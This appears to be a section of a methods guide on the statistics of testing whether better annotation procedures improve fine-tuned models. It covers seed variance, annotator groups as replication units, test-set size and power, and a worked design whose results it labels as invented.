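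Correlating annotator agreement with model accuracy across existing datasets takes the least work of any design, but its results are the easiest to misread. The comparison of reward models trained on HelpSteer2 and its rivals uses this design. Agreement and accuracy could rise together even if training labels had no effect, because harder tasks lower both. Noisy test labels also lower both, since a 90% accurate model scores 86% when 95% of the test labels are right and 82% when 90% are. The correlation can even be in the wrong direction. In the two crowdsourcing trials from 2021, better procedures lowered agreement by producing harder items.

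### Seeds and training updates

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how easily a difference between seeds can be mistaken for an effect of the data. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek and could not raise accuracy above that of the original model. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five new datasets. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training recipe.

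They used the standard formula for the number of seeds each condition needs:

seeds = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. With σ at 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect (6.3 points) takes about 11 seeds per condition, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points takes about 40.

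Seed noise varies widely between set-ups. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, four models trained on all 2,818 examples scored within 0.1 points of one another, while two trained on the same 564 examples differed by 2.3 points. The easiest precaution is to train the baseline five times first. Three runs are too few to estimate σ well, especially if, as with the Greek models, one run in three fails badly.

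Training with several seeds shows how much full runs vary only if each run is trained separately from the start. Song and colleagues continued training from one shared model, saved at step 1,000 of 1,254, with five seeds per condition. Every run with repaired labels beat every run without them on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed. But the runs within a condition shared the first four fifths of their training, so their spread understates how much full runs would differ.

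A smaller dataset also gives the model fewer training updates over the same number of passes, a difference that can go unnoticed in a comparison. An update is one adjustment of the model's parameters, made after a batch of examples. Khan and Misri's smallest set, 143 examples, gave 12 updates, and the full set gave 160. To see how much this mattered, they retrained on 143 and 564 examples until each run reached about 160 updates. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points in both cases, but neither rise was significant (p = 0.145 and 0.130), and each was smaller than the 2.3-point difference between two ordinary seeds. Most of the gap to the full set remained, which suggests that the examples mattered more than the updates.

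Training every model for the same number of updates is not neutral either, because the extra passes also made the models' confidence much less reliable. A developer should report both versions whenever the training sets differ in size. This includes any procedure that discards contested items, since removing a third of the items also removes a third of the training if the number of passes stays the same.

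### Separate groups as the unit of replication

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, treats training seeds as the units of replication and warns against counting 200 test questions as 200 independent training runs. Similarly, five seeds trained on labels from one group of annotators provide data on only one group.

Suppose one group of annotators follows the old guidelines and another follows the new ones. Models trained with five seeds on each set of labels average 84% accuracy for the old guidelines and 86% for the new, with almost no spread between seeds. This is convincing evidence that the second set of labels trains a better model, but not that the new guidelines would do so again, because the second group may have had an excellent annotator. To test the guidelines, the developer has to have other people label the data under both versions.

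If groups under the same procedure differ by a standard deviation of σ_g, and seeds by σ_s, the variance of a procedure's average over G groups with S seeds each is

σ_g² / G + σ_s² / (G × S)

Adding seeds shrinks only the second term. The table shows the standard error for different ways of using 15 training runs on each of two procedures, assuming both standard deviations are one point. The standard error is how far the measured difference typically is from the true one.

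| Groups per procedure | Seeds per group | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.46 points |
| 3 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.52 |

Groups cost money and seeds take only computing time, so the best split is rarely the one in the last row. But with only one group per procedure, a developer cannot estimate σ_g, so the true uncertainty of the result is unknown. A developer with many crowdworkers can create groups by dividing them at random, as long as each group labels the whole training set.

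### How many test items

The usual test for two models scored on the same items is McNemar's, which uses only the items that exactly one model gets right. Suppose there are 200 such items out of 2,000. If one model gets 120 of them right and the other gets 80, the gain is two percentage points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. If the split is 110 to 90, the gain is one point, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.

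When two models differ on a share *d* of *n* items, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is about √(d/n). With 10% of 2,000 items, that is 0.7 points. To detect a real gain four times out of five, the test needs the gain to be about 2.8 times the standard error, so the experiment can reliably detect only gains of about two points or more. The 10% is realistic, because even two of Khan and Misri's models trained on the same clean labels with different seeds disagreed on 9.5% of the test items.

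| Test items | Models differ on 5% | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Comparing the two scores as if they came from different test sets loses much of this precision. For two models that are about 85% accurate, the standard error would be 1.1 points instead of 0.7, and the developer would need about two and a half times as many test items to bring it back down to 0.7.

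Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest detectable gain for several popular test sets of the time. For a film-review test set with 1,821 items, it was about 1.0 points, but the papers that claimed a new record on it reported an average gain of 0.6. They recommend simulating the experiment in advance by assuming a gain and a disagreement rate, generating thousands of artificial results, running the planned significance test on each, and counting how often it detects the gain.

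Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. If the true gain is one point and the standard error is 0.7, the test has about a 29% chance of detecting it. The measured gain must be at least 1.4 points to be significant, so every significant gain overstates the true one by at least 40%.

Written answers add another source of random variation, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance into one part from the choice of questions and one from the variation in answers. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models at about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for a developer to detect the difference by comparing their overall scores, or by 8 points if the developer compares them question by question. Also averaging several answers per question lowers the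 detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of questions, which only a larger test set can reduce.

### A full design

The following design suits a developer who is deciding whether to pay for better annotation and can choose between short guidelines, detailed guidelines, and detailed guidelines plus practice sessions with feedback.

1. Write down the main comparison and the smallest gain that would justify the extra cost.
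2. Draw 4,000 texts at random, remove near-duplicates, and set 2,000 aside as the test set.
3. Assign annotators at random to nine separate groups, three per procedure. Each group labels the same 2,000 training texts, without contact with the others.
4. Have two other experts label the test set independently and settle their disagreements. They also label 500 of the training texts, without seeing the groups' labels, to measure each group's accuracy.
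5. Fine-tune the same model on each group's labels with five seeds, for 45 runs in all. Decide when to stop training on a held-back part of the group's own labels, because a real project would have nothing better.
6. Average the five seeds within each group, then compare the nine averages.

The experts cost the most. At the wages assumed earlier, 18,000 crowdworker labels cost about $1,100, plus the practice sessions. Two experts labelling 2,500 texts each cost about $16,700. Reviewing only the disagreements would reduce this cost, and the developer can reuse the test set in later experiments.

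Two additions to the experiment take little extra work. Scoring the model before fine-tuning shows whether training on the labels improved it. This check exposed a weakness in one of the 2021 trials, where the new data barely improved the model. Training five more models on labels with deliberately inserted systematic errors shows whether the experiment can detect known damage.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

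| Procedure | Labels right, by group | Average | Model accuracy, by group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guidelines | 86, 89, 89 | 88 | 82.1, 84.0, 82.6 | 82.9 |
| Detailed guidelines | 91, 90, 95 | 92 | 83.4, 84.9, 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Detailed guidelines and practice | 94, 97, 97 | 96 | 85.7, 84.6, 85.9 | 85.4 |

Groups under the same procedure differ by a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. With nine groups and three averages, six independent pieces of information remain for estimating that spread, and the 95% margin for the difference between two procedures is

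2.45 × 0.83 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.7 points

Detailed guidelines combined with practice sessions scored 2.5 points higher than short guidelines (interval 0.8 to 4.2). Detailed guidelines alone scored 1.4 points higher (interval −0.3 to 3.1). If scores also varied by about 0.8 points between seeds within a group, treating all 45 runs as independent would shrink the margin of error to about 0.8 points, half its proper size, and make both gains look reliable.

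The margin is based on the assumption that group averages follow a bell curve, and nine averages are too few to check this. A permutation test doesn't need that assumption. It counts how many ways of dividing the groups between two procedures would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With three groups per procedure, there are only 20 ways to divide them, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. With four, there are 70 ways, and the p-value can be as low as 0.03. A developer who relies on this test for a single comparison therefore needs at least four groups per procedure to get a p-value below 0.05.

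The group averages do not show how much the result depends on the particular 2,000 test items. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) handled the same problem by resampling test items thousands of times, keeping every model's and seed's answer with its item. Here, each resampled item would keep all 45 of its answers. If the gain varies widely between resamples, the test set is too small, even if the groups are consistent.

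### Points of model accuracy per point of label accuracy

The nine groups also give an estimate of the exchange rate. Plot each group's model accuracy against its label accuracy and fit a straight line. If x is a group's label accuracy, y its model accuracy, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all nine groups, the slope is

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 32.1 / 122 = 0.26

In this example, each extra point of label accuracy is associated with about 0.26 more points of model accuracy, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.45. That interval includes both rates from the experiment with inserted errors, 0.17 for random errors and 0.37 for systematic ones, so even 45 runs were not enough to tell which rate is closer to the effect of the developer's own annotators' errors.

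Errors in measuring label accuracy make the fitted line flatter. An accuracy of 92% estimated from 500 texts has a standard error of 1.2 points, which would lower this slope by about a tenth. Dividing the 2.5-point gap in model accuracy between the best and worst procedures by the 8-point gap in label accuracy gives 0.31, an estimate that is less sensitive to this problem. This estimate also relies on the random assignment, whereas differences between groups under the same procedure may have other causes. For example, careful annotators might make fewer errors, and less systematic ones.

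Errors in the test labels also flatten the line. If 97% of the experts' test labels are right and the errors are independent, the true slope is 0.26 / 0.94 = 0.28.

A single slope also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of error that each procedure removed, which can be identified from the experts' 500 labels. If the short guidelines led all three groups to confuse the same two categories, and the detailed ones corrected this, most of the model's gain may come from that correction. Raising label accuracy another point by catching careless mistakes would then improve the model much less.

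### How to read a result of no difference

Often, a result is not significant because the experiment was too imprecise to detect the effect. Khan and Misri's run with 10% random errors lost almost no accuracy, but its interval included losses of up to 1.7 points. A loss that large would be 0.17 points per point of label accuracy, the same rate as at 20% noise, so the two results do not contradict each other.

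The interval matters more than the p-value. Suppose the detailed guidelines are worth their cost only if they add at least one point. In the invented results, the interval for their gain runs from −0.3 to 3.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether they are worth it. If the interval had run from −0.7 to 0.8, the gain would not have been significant either, but the developer could have kept the short guidelines with some confidence.

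When the interval is narrow and the gain still close to zero, the cause could lie at any step between annotator and score:

- The experts' check of 500 training texts may show that the groups' labels were equally accurate. Then the procedure failed to improve the labels, and the experiment says nothing about what better labels do.
- Voting may have removed the difference before training began. Comparing the accuracy of single labels with that of the merged ones would show it.
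- The model may already have had enough data. Retraining on 500 of the 2,000 texts tests this, because label quality should matter more there.
- The test labels may share errors with the cheaper procedure. The count of old, wrong answers that each model repeats would reveal it.
- If even the models trained on deliberately damaged labels scored as well as the rest, the experiment could not have detected anything smaller.

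Small gains take many groups to confirm. At 0.26 points of model accuracy per point of label accuracy, raising label accuracy from 92% to 96% would add about one point of model accuracy. If groups differ by 0.8 points, the formula for seeds, applied to groups, gives about 11 groups per procedure for a four-in-five chance of detecting that gain. A developer who cannot run 22 groups can still run three per procedure, report the wide interval, and combine the result with those from later projects that use the same test set.
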